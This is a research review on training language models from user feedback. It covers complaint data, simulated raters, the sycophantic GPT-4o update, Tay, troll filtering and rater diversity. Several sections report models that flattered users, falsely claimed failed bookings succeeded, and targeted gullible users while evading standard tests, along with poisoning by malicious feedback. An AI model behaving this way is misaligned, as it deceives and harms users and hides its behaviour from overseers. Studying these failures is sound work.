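Liu and colleagues, whose hand-labelled conversations showed how often users object, also tested whether training on those objections improves a model. They used two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, and 20,000 conversations for each kind of training. GPT-4o-mini wrote the new replies. Since it was a stronger model than the ones in the original chats, copying its replies could improve a small model even if the complaints were worthless. Liu and colleagues therefore compared three sets of replies from GPT-4o-mini:

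- answers to randomly chosen requests
- answers to requests that had led to a complaint, written without seeing the complaint
- revised answers to those requests, written with the complaint in view.

They also tried KTO, with the responses that users had praised as desirable and the ones they had complained about as undesirable.

GPT-4 graded the trained models' answers to two sets of questions. MTBench has 80 two-part questions that people wrote to cover common kinds of request. WildBench has harder, longer questions taken from real chats, and Liu and colleagues used 500 of them. The table shows the scores after training on conversations from WildChat. Higher scores are better, and the two scales are unrelated.

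| Training | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers revised in view of the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

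On MTBench, the answers revised using the complaint gave the best result for both models. On WildBench, they did worse than either set of answers written without the complaint, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Training on LMSYS conversations gave the same pattern on WildBench. On MTBench, the revised answers again helped Vicuna, but made no difference to Mistral compared with new answers to the same requests.

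Mistral's large improvement on WildBench comes mainly from copying a stronger model. Random requests were enough to produce the improvement, and the content of the complaints reduced it.

Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Learning from complaints may help with easy questions but not hard ones. Alternatively, WildBench questions may already be clear and complete, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows the questions less closely.

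The way Liu and colleagues built their training examples supports the guessing explanation. The revised answer responds to both the request and the complaint, but the training examples pair it with the request alone. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model learns to give a vegan recipe to anyone who asks for pasta. Jeong and colleagues found a similar problem with doctors' edits, which taught models to add facts that were not in the patient's record. Liu and colleagues did not separate complaints that applied to everyone from those that applied to one user, so they may have trained on many such examples.

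KTO's results were probably weak because its labels included praise that users gave for inappropriate answers and because GPT-4o-mini had missed most of the feedback.

Shi and colleagues got a better result from complaints, reporting that models trained on their pairs matched users' preferences significantly better on standard benchmarks and on their own test. In that test, GPT-4o compares two responses using a checklist of what the user wanted. The checklists come from the same procedure as the training pairs, so the test partly measures whether a model has learned what GPT-4o tends to infer from complaints.

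### The dispute over noise

Liu and colleagues concluded that complaints are a noisy source of training data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that complaints are useful, and that automated judges (language models that researchers use to compare responses) do not detect the improvement from training on complaints.

To test this with known errors, they took 500 difficult requests, mostly about code, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, by inserting a different kind of error into each version: reversing a cause and its effect, leaving out something essential, swapping a name or number, or inverting a logical condition. It also wrote complaints about each error in the style of a hurried user. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, then each revised every faulty answer twice, once with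 the complaint and once without it.

They also took 1,000 real complaints from public chats, keeping only those that seemed to apply to everyone. For both sets, the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro judged from the complaint whether each revision had fixed the problem.

| Revising model | Inserted errors fixed without the complaint | Inserted errors fixed with it | Real complaints resolved without seeing them | Real complaints resolved after seeing them |
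|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 26% | 53% |

More detailed complaints helped more. A complaint that explained the fix raised Qwen3-8B's success rate by about 32 percentage points, one that only named the problem raised it by 17, and a bare "wrong" raised it by 10. For Gemini 3 Flash, the increases were about 9, 6 and 3 points. A thumbs down is roughly equivalent to a bare "wrong", so these figures give some idea of how much a developer loses when a user doesn't explain.

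Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had Gemini 3.1 Pro read the conversation, without showing it the complaint, and choose the better of the two revisions. For the real complaints, it chose the revision Gemini 3 Flash made without the complaint 55.4% of the time and the one made with the complaint 32.5% of the time, and called the rest ties. For Qwen3-8B's revisions, the figures were 51.8% and 35.0%.

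Some of these choices may be reasonable, because both revisions may have fixed the problem and one may be better written. The researchers therefore looked only at cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem and the other did not. The judge chose the fixed version in 34% of these cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B.

Two further results suggest why. Revisions made with the complaint changed the content more often, while those made without it were more likely to polish the style, which the judge seemed to favour. The judge also had trouble with the same problems as the reviser, and a judge that can't spot an error has no reason to prefer the answer without it. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions of the inserted errors, it was right 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix alone, but only 72.2% on errors it had needed a complaint to fix.

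Similarly, Shi and colleagues had found that without a checklist, GPT-4o often preferred the reply that ignored the user's wishes. Giving it the checklist brought its choices closer to what users had asked for.

### How far the reply succeeds

The evidence of biased judging is convincing for the inserted errors, because the researchers knew what was wrong and human annotators largely agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro about which revisions had fixed it (kappa = 0.81).

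The figures for real complaints are much less reliable. Annotators checked 63 of those revisions, and their agreement with Gemini 3.1 Pro on whether the problem was fixed had a kappa of only 0.24. The rises from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53% therefore depend on Gemini's judgments, which people often disagreed with. The same judgments identified the cases in which only one revision had fixed the problem. The annotators also said they couldn't be sure that the revisions had introduced no new errors.

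The measure favours revisions made by a model that has seen the complaint. It counts a revision as a success if it did what the user asked, and a model that has read the request will do that more often. If the user is wrong, following the complaint makes the reply worse but still counts as a success. This problem doesn't arise with the inserted errors, because every complaint about them is correct. Real users are less reliable, and Huang's estimates suggest that they push back almost as often when the assistant is right to challenge them as when it is wrong.

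Judging bias also can't explain all of Liu and colleagues' results. Before training, they had a reward model compare the revised answers with answers the revising model wrote from scratch. On LMSYS, the revised answers won only 19% of the time when the reward model was given just the original request, which fits the claim that judges overlook what the user wanted. But they still won only 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint. GPT-4 graded both MTBench and WildBench, so a general bias against learning from complaints should have hidden the gains on both.

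The two studies also measure different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave models a complaint about a reply and had them revise it, without changing any weights. Liu and colleagues trained models and tested them on new questions from other people. A complaint can help a model fix one recipe, while training on it teaches the model something false about recipes in general. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but they didn't test this. They cite two studies that do train models on such feedback, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* by Jin and colleagues (2025) and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* by Buening and colleagues (2026).

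Their strict selection of complaints may matter as much as their criticism of judges. They discarded more than half of the complaints before measuring anything, while Liu and colleagues trained on all kinds. Complaints may well be noisy when a developer uses all of them but useful after careful filtering. To test this directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on filtered complaints and another on unfiltered ones, then have people who knew what the users wanted grade the results.

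### Simulating the user's verdict

Another way to avoid the judging problem is to train a model to rate replies as the user would. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro read WildChat conversations and wrote what the user might have thought of each reply, including a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers told it to consider only things a user could notice. They then trained Google's Gemma 3 models to produce these assessments along with the user's next message.

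A simulated user of this kind can talk to an assistant during training and give a reward after every turn, even when the user's next message contains no complaint. Naous and colleagues report that assistants trained this way were about as good as those trained with a separate judge and took less than half the computation to train.

The ratings are still partly guesswork, because WildChat users didn't rate the replies they received. The simulators learned from ratings that Gemini inferred from what users had typed. On conversations held back from training, the ratings from the three sizes of simulator had correlations of 0.39 to 0.45 with Gemini's. If Gemini mistakes a polite message for a satisfied one, the simulators will learn the same mistake.

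### Learning from polite users

Polite user reactions can seriously harm a model that trains on them every day. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, working as a shopping assistant in a simulated online shop. Each day it attempted 30 purchases, and a simulated user reacted to each one. Each night, a judge selected the successful attempts, and the model trained on them. A daily test on other purchases scored the model out of 100.

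When the judge had access to the true outcome of each attempt, the score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, the score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. Giving the model the user's reaction as well didn't prevent the decline. In year-long runs, models that judged themselves with access to the user's words peaked at 52 in the first week and ended at an average of 5.

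Kongsilp then had a separate model judge each attempt from only the request and the user's reaction. One version gave full marks when a user who had received nothing gave up politely, for example by writing "thank you so much for trying" and leaving. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night, by which point each had trained on one to three such messages, and they never recovered.

A later version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. In a test on recorded reactions, it wrongly counted as successes 1.0% of those in which the user gave up or complained politely, down from 15.8%. Four of the five runs with this judge scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by the runs given the true outcome.

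The stricter judge also rejected much genuine approval, which left about two training examples a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the runs that were given the outcome. By day 60 the four surviving runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of their examples were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why. The shortage of examples may not fully explain the drop, since some earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

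These results come from very small models and simulated users, and the shopping task was simple: nearly everything the model learned or forgot was whether to complete a purchase. The results may not carry over to a large chatbot that a company retrains every few months on millions of reactions, but the mistake about politeness easily could. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o look for gratitude as one sign of satisfaction, and many of Meta's hearts came at the end of a conversation, when people are inclined to be polite.

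Interpreting a user's reaction correctly helps little if the user doesn't know what happened. Kongsilp also tested the stricter judge on simulated customer service, where the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. Customers sincerely thanked the agent for changes it had never made or had got wrong. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it selected for training were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks that a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed fell from 23% to 4%. Training only on true successes also lowered the overall share, to 13%, possibly because most of those successes were airline bookings and the model got worse at other tasks.

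Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only where the user could check the result. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with pancakes can check the answer as soon as she makes the batter, but a user can't check a confident summary of a contract she hasn't read, even if she thanks the chatbot for it. A developer who has only the chat log would see a satisfied user in both cases.

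## Sycophancy, manipulation and bad-faith feedback

Suppose a man tells a chatbot he plans to quit his job and spend his savings opening a café. The chatbot calls the plan bold and well thought out, and he presses thumbs up. He judged the reply in a few seconds, but it may take him a year to find out whether the advice was good. He also enjoyed the praise because the plan is his, and he may not know enough about cafés to notice that the reply ignored the rent. A crowd worker rating the same reply might know just as little about cafés, but would have no savings or pride at stake.

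A model that learns from many such ratings can become sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users or agrees with them instead of telling them the truth or serving their interests. Agreeing with the man isn't necessarily sycophantic, because the café may be a good idea. But he would probably have pressed thumbs up either way, so his rating doesn't help the developer tell good advice from flattery.

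### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. Four days later, it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and being liked by users. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to how memory is used. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable replies, probably amplified the shift towards it.

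For example, suppose the primary reward gives an honest reply 2 points and a flattering one 1, while the reward based on user ratings gives the honest reply 1 point and the flattering one 5. If the ratings reward has a fifth of the primary reward's weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 2.2 to 2.0, but raising that weight to three tenths puts the flattering reply ahead, 2.5 to 2.3.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it doesn't report retraining the model without the new reward to see whether the flattery went away. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first post on the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also said OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to shape its models, so only the extra reward was new. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

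Automated tests looked good before the release. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, the small number who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy. It released the new version because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

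The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, among other things, and the company had just trained the model to earn better ones. Users who enjoyed the flattery would have made the new version look like an improvement.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give hands-on testing more weight, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to comment before a launch. In the first post, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when users eventually learn the truth, as the café owner would, but it helps less when they go on believing false praise, for example about a novel they never show anyone else.

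### Training on simulated approval

Training for approval can produce worse behavior than flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained small models on ratings from simulated users, and the resulting models lied.

Williams and colleagues used about 128,000 opening situations written by a language model. In some, the user talked about a personal problem such as gambling, or asked whether to try something risky. In others, the user wanted to book a ticket or asked a political question. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training, played the assistant. A language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the assistant on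 both groups with KTO, and repeated the process with the new version.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see that, and they tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned an error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to discourage the user from taking the trip. In one of the personal conversations, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was thinking of taking medicines from work to sell, and the trained model called the plan clever.

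At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for the personal conversations, since many people would value an uncomfortable truth. They made most of the users sensible and kept a minority, gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, who still rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

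The context of each rated reply included a description of the user, so KTO made encouragement more likely after a description of a gullible person and honest advice more likely after a description of an independent one.

The descriptions were an obvious clue to which users were susceptible, so Williams and colleagues tried removing or replacing them. Half the users in these tests were susceptible. In one version, the descriptions differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the others, and the model learned to tell them apart by colour. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. Without a clear clue, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others, who would never have rewarded the harmful behaviour.

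Ordinary tests mostly failed to detect the change. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference. If a model misbehaves with only one user in fifty, a random sample of 100 conversations will contain about two bad ones, and a standard test may contain none of the cues that trigger the behaviour. OpenAI's plan to test for sycophancy before release could fail in the same way.

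#### Attempted remedies

Williams and colleagues first mixed in public preference data meant to make models helpful and safe. Even when this data made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harm in the personal conversations. But it improved the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer could easily have concluded that it had worked.

They also had GPT-4o-mini check each conversation and veto the harmful ones before training. They tried three versions of the check, using a general instruction, a list of written principles or a five-point scale of harm, and a fourth version in which the vetoed replies served as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

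In the booking task, the filter stopped the assistant from claiming false success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. GPT-4o-mini let many of these conversations through, even though they included the failed booking and its instructions described hiding an error as deception. The simulation may have made the assistant more likely to discourage booking, because the error message included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error.

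In the personal and political conversations, the filter removed most of the bad examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. A developer who inspected the filtered data might have found nothing alarming.

The main weakness of these experiments is that language models, not people, gave the ratings. Language models may reward bad advice more consistently than people do, and real booking tools usually work. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but those are still small. As evidence from people, Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human feedback led models to mislead paid annotators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues argue that users should be easier to exploit than annotators, because a model usually has no information about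 the annotator but may have a lot about the user.

### What real users reward

Later studies of real ratings support part of this account. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real chatbot conversations for "disempowerment potential", roughly a risk that the assistant would leave users with less control over their own beliefs or choices. It reports that, among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for every type of risk it examined. This doesn't show that users were rewarding the risky part, because people may rate personal conversations more warmly than requests for help with a spreadsheet.

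The most detailed counter-evidence comes from Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They took three collections of human choices between replies and used a language model to score how strongly each reply validated the user's claim and to judge whether the claim deserved validation. In the first collection, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowd workers chose as if they had written the requests themselves. The second comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote between two models' replies. The third, Community Alignment, has choices by annotators in five countries and is meant to capture differences in values.

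The table shows how much more often people preferred the more validating reply than the less validating one, in percentage points.

| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people have only a weak general preference for agreement, and that much of this preference is appropriate because users are often right. They say this undermines the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

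Their results are less reassuring about feedback from users in particular. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's voters are the most like ordinary users, and they favoured validation most strongly where a user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. This result could rest on few comparisons, because the researchers included any category with more than 100. But the contrast with Community Alignment suggests that the results depend heavily on who is judging and what the developer asks of them.

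Even a weak preference in user feedback can have a large effect after training. Meta found that users were somewhat more likely to give hearts to responses that said goodbye, and a model trained on those hearts learned to say goodbye too early.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found sources of sycophancy that don't involve users' ratings. When they trained a small model with an automated judge, rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness led to inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than rubrics that played those values down. Giving a model a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement more, by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models, which fits OpenAI's suspicion about memory. A developer who stopped training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could therefore still have a sycophantic model.

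### Tay and the trolls

The users discussed so far were sincere, even when their ratings rewarded bad replies. Others try to make a system worse on purpose, as happened with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft launched in March 2016 and took down about 16 hours later. Microsoft intended Tay to learn more about language as it chatted with more people (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

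Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" but didn't explain how it worked, PCWorld reported. Many people believed that users had told Tay to repeat offensive phrases and that it had then added them to its vocabulary. A chatbot can repeat a phrase on command without learning anything, so Tay is weak evidence about what malicious feedback does to a model in training. It is better evidence that a small organised group can determine what other users see.

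Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways of filtering out bad-faith users. They trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using about 200 messages labelled by simulated users who contributed around ten each. In the main test, half of these users were honest and half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

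To find suspicious labels, Ju and colleagues trained the program on part of the data and had it predict the labels in the rest. They could then remove any label that differed from the prediction, or remove everything from a user whose labels differed too often. They also tried a trust score, which combined the plausibility of a label with that of the same user's other labels.

The table shows how often the final program was wrong. "Hidden abuse" refers to trolls who sent only hard-to-recognise unsafe messages and marked them all as safe.

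| Filter | Honest users only | Half trolls | Half trolls, hidden abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Trust score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Filters that looked at users as well as single labels worked best against ordinary trolls, because someone who gives one false label has usually given others. When the abuse was hidden, no filter did better than using none, and most made things worse. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of hidden abuse, so the program had no way to learn that the labels were false.

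Ju and colleagues then studied BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Crowd workers judged 31% of people's messages to it as poor quality, and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate. In a test on 527 messages, a score of each user's overall trustworthiness identified bad messages better than a filter that judged each message alone. Ju and colleagues did not retrain the chatbot to see whether this filtering improved it.

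A determined attacker may be able to act alone. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user's ratings can implant false claims in a small language model.

### Defences and what they cost

Many defences against bad-faith feedback would not have prevented the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update. The users who liked its flattery were presumably sincere and acting independently, so a filter for fake or coordinated ratings would not have removed their ratings. To deal with sycophancy, a developer needs to weigh users' approval against some other judgement of the response.

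One option is a separate reward for safety or honesty, which trained annotators can supply. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, because signals from users remained noisy even after heavy filtering. Meta used predictions of whether a user would press thumbs up or continue the conversation only to help select training examples. But the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and Meta's aim was to increase engagement. Replacing users' feedback with annotators' rankings doesn't protect users' interests if the annotators also judge replies by how much people will enjoy them.

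A separate reward also covers only the faults its designers anticipated. A reward for avoiding toxic language wouldn't penalise warm praise for a bad café plan, but might well penalise the comedian's cruel joke about the mayor. The more weight the developer gives this reward, the less any user's correction can change the model.

Human review before training can catch mistakes that an automatic filter misses. But it costs money, exposes private conversations to strangers, and is too slow to cover more than a fraction of the ratings on a large service. Reviewers can also judge only what they see. If a model says it made a booking and the log doesn't show that the booking failed, the false confirmation looks like good service. And when a user's correction reflects a local norm, a reviewer from outside the community may take it for a mistake or an attack.

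Limiting the number of ratings per user is simpler. If a developer accepts at most ten ratings from each account, someone who rates 500 replies has no more influence than someone who rates ten. But an attacker can open more accounts, and the developer loses most of the corrections from its most committed users, such as someone who has spent months teaching an AI companion to stop insulting them. The developer also has to know which ratings came from the same person. Anthropic removes that link before using ratings, so it would have to apply any limit first.

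Trust scores need the same link, and they can mistake unusual opinions for dishonest ones. In the version tested by Ju and colleagues, the score for one label is

$$\alpha f + (1-\alpha)\,g$$

where $f$ is the probability that the program gives to the user's label, $g$ is the average of that probability over the user's other labels, and $\alpha$ sets how much the single label counts. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the developer drops anything that scores below 0.5. A surprising label with an $f$ of 0.4 scores 0.65 if it comes from a user whose other labels average 0.9, so the developer keeps it. From a user whose other labels average 0.2, the same label scores 0.3, and the developer drops it.

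A troll might average 0.2, but so might a comedian who consistently marks cruel jokes as acceptable when most people call them offensive. The program learned from everyone's labels what to expect, so her consistent disagreement with the majority lowers her average. Even in Ju and colleagues' test, where every honest user agreed about what was safe, only 54% of what the most accurate filter removed came from trolls. That share could be lower when honest users disagree.

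Requiring agreement across independent users does the most to exclude small groups. Suppose 100,000 people see a certain kind of reply, 1% of those who dislike it report it, and the developer acts only after 20 reports. If one person in ten dislikes the reply, the developer receives about 100 reports. If it offends only a community that makes up one in a thousand of those who see it, 100 people are offended and the developer receives about one report. The developer would do nothing even if everyone in that community objected sincerely and for the same good reason, yet 20 friends who agreed to send false reports would reach the threshold.

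A developer can try to stop the friends by checking that reports are independent, for instance by discounting those that arrive together or use similar words. But reports from a real community often have these features too, because its members read the same forums, share screenshots of offensive replies and use the same terms to explain what is wrong with them. When companion users post their complaints on Reddit and encourage others to report the same character, the reports will arrive in a burst, just as they would in an organised attack.

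Lowering the threshold to five reports would still leave out the community of 100, and an attacker would need only a quarter as many reports. The developer could instead check whether a community's members agree with one another, which would allow a small group with a settled norm to qualify. But the developer would have to know who belongs to the group, and some users, such as transgender people in countries where they face prosecution, have good reason not to disclose that.

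## Users, crowd workers and experts as sources of local norms

A comedian who finds a model's joke about the mayor too mild knows what makes her audience laugh. A crowd worker who rates the same joke may never have been to a comedy club, but the developer can choose which crowd workers to ask and put the same question to all of them. A member of the developer's safety team can compare the joke with a written policy and explain the decision to anyone who complains. If the three disagree, the developer has to decide whose judgement to train the model on.

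### The case for each source

Users often know things that a developer wouldn't think to ask about. Turgut (2025), in *Incorporating User Feedback into Post-Training LLM Improvement to Promote Hermeneutical Justice*, makes this argument about marginalised groups such as people with ADHD. Training data contains too little accurate text about these groups, so models may repeat stereotypes. If a user only flags a stereotype, the developer still has to find an accurate description, and may have no better information than the training data provides.

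Turgut designed a form that asks users to compare a response with their own experience, mark the inaccurate passage and rewrite it. Eight people with ADHD tried it alongside a form modelled on current feedback controls, and Turgut concludes that the new form led to more concrete and precise feedback. The trial was small and didn't include any model training. Turgut also warns that users may sense that a description of them is wrong without having the words to correct it.

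The main advantage of crowd workers is that a developer can control which responses they see, how many of them judge each one, and what mix of ages or backgrounds they have. But a crowd worker from outside a community can misread it. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that crowdsourced datasets systematically mark harmless phrases in African American English as toxic.

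Experts can apply one standard across thousands of cases, give reasons, and recognise dangers that most people would miss, such as a coded insult. But the standard often comes from the developer, and an expert who applies it perfectly may still know nothing about the setting where the model is used, such as a comedy forum.

Users, crowd workers and experts are roles, and one person can have several. The doctors who corrected AI-drafted notes in the study by Jeong and colleagues were both users and experts, and a developer can hire comedians as crowd workers. So if crowd workers and users disagree, the cause may be their roles or the particular people in them.

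### Harms that experts see and crowds don't

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had experts and crowd workers judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The crowd workers were 104 people in the United States of different ages and ethnic groups. The researchers had removed 19 others for careless work. Each crowd worker answered 16 questions about every conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. For the expert label, one trust and safety specialist judged each conversation and a pool of five experts checked the result.

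The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of the conversations. The expert was usually stricter when they disagreed. In 30% of all conversations, the expert found the conversation unsafe and the crowd found it safe, while the reverse happened in 4%.

The experts may have noticed real dangers that the crowd overlooked. But they also write the guidelines that raters follow, and those guidelines treat promoting a brand or engaging with a controversial political topic as a safety problem. Some of the experts' extra strictness could therefore reflect company policy rather than a better ability to spot harm. Aroyo and colleagues had no independent record of harm to check the ratings against.

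Majority voting also understates the crowd's concern. About a third of the individual ratings were "unsafe". If 45 of the 104 raters call a conversation unsafe and the other 59 call it safe, the majority label is "safe", even if the 45 include nearly everyone from the group that the chatbot insulted. The 34% gap can't be applied to ordinary chats, because the researchers chose provocative conversations and made sure to include many unsafe ones.

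Aroyo and colleagues also found that levels of agreement varied between ethnic groups, but say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of opinion from mistakes and poorly designed questions. With so many raters per conversation, a developer can at least see that people disagree. Most such tasks use only three to five raters, so a minority view may not appear at all.

### Who is in the sample

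Matching crowd workers to a population should help, but the match has to suit the purpose. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

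These crowd workers were more like users than most crowd workers are, because they chose their own topics. Their preferences still differed when they asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked.

Participants also disagreed about whether an AI model should reflect their values at all. Before the conversations, they rated how important various qualities were in a model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with fairly little spread. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, and answers varied widely. A developer who adapts a model to local norms will please some members of a community but make a change that others never asked for.

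Kirk and colleagues then tested how much the choice of raters matters. They drew a group of participants at random, let that group pick its favourite model, and calculated how well the choice suited everyone else. They repeated this many times with groups of 10 to 100 people, using samples matched to the British and American populations.

Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited other people badly. When only men chose, people who weren't men tended to be worse off. In the American sample, a group of 100 white participants appeared to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than a representative group of 100, but worse for people who weren't white. Because white people make up most of the population, a developer who measured only the average would have seen an improvement.

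No model suited everyone. If the best model for the American sample were shown alongside three others picked at random, it would be a participant's favourite only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

OpenAI's GPT models ranked much lower among PRISM's paid participants than among Chatbot Arena's volunteer voters. Paid raters and volunteers may want different things, but the gap could also arise because PRISM participants talked more about controversial subjects and less about programming, or because the researchers told the models to keep their answers to 50 words.

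### What raters have to choose from

Even a perfectly matched sample of raters can't reveal a preference that none of the available responses would satisfy. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want it to affirm their faith, and others would prefer secular comfort. If the model writes only secular replies, raters' comparisons of them won't reveal this difference.

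To find out how serious the problem is, the researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose between four responses to each. Three were written to differ in values, and the fourth came from an ordinary model. They looked at two scales that explain much of the variation in worldwide surveys of values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression.

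In every country, people's choices were spread widely around the middle of both scales. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, almost all their average scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, which contained only 41% of people's scores. The comparison leaves out cases where people chose the ordinary model's answer, so it may exaggerate the gap between models and people.

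Taking several answers from a model doesn't help much. On average, only 15% of sets of four contained at least one answer with traditional values, and 30% contained one that emphasised security. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

Deliberately varying the answers made a large difference to what a model could learn. For the PRISM conversations, the researchers had GPT-4o choose whichever answer better matched a given value, such as tradition. They then trained two Llama models on its choices, using several methods, including imitation and DPO. With the original PRISM answers, the trained models beat the untrained ones on that value little more often than chance. With the varied answers, they won about 70 to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o both chose the answers and graded the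 results, the experiment shows what models can learn from the answers but doesn't show what any human group would teach them.

Zhang and colleagues used the same method to vary the answers in their Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons aren't in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same answers. In 44% of comparisons, the annotator also explained the choice. An explanation such as "too disrespectful to older people" would help a developer tell a clash of values from a dislike of long sentences.

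People who edit responses aren't limited to the options a model gives them. A comedian who is shown four gentle jokes can only pick the least gentle, but if she can edit them, she can write a cruel one herself. This advantage isn't specific to users, since a developer could also pay crowd workers or experts to rewrite responses.

### Training on one group's ratings

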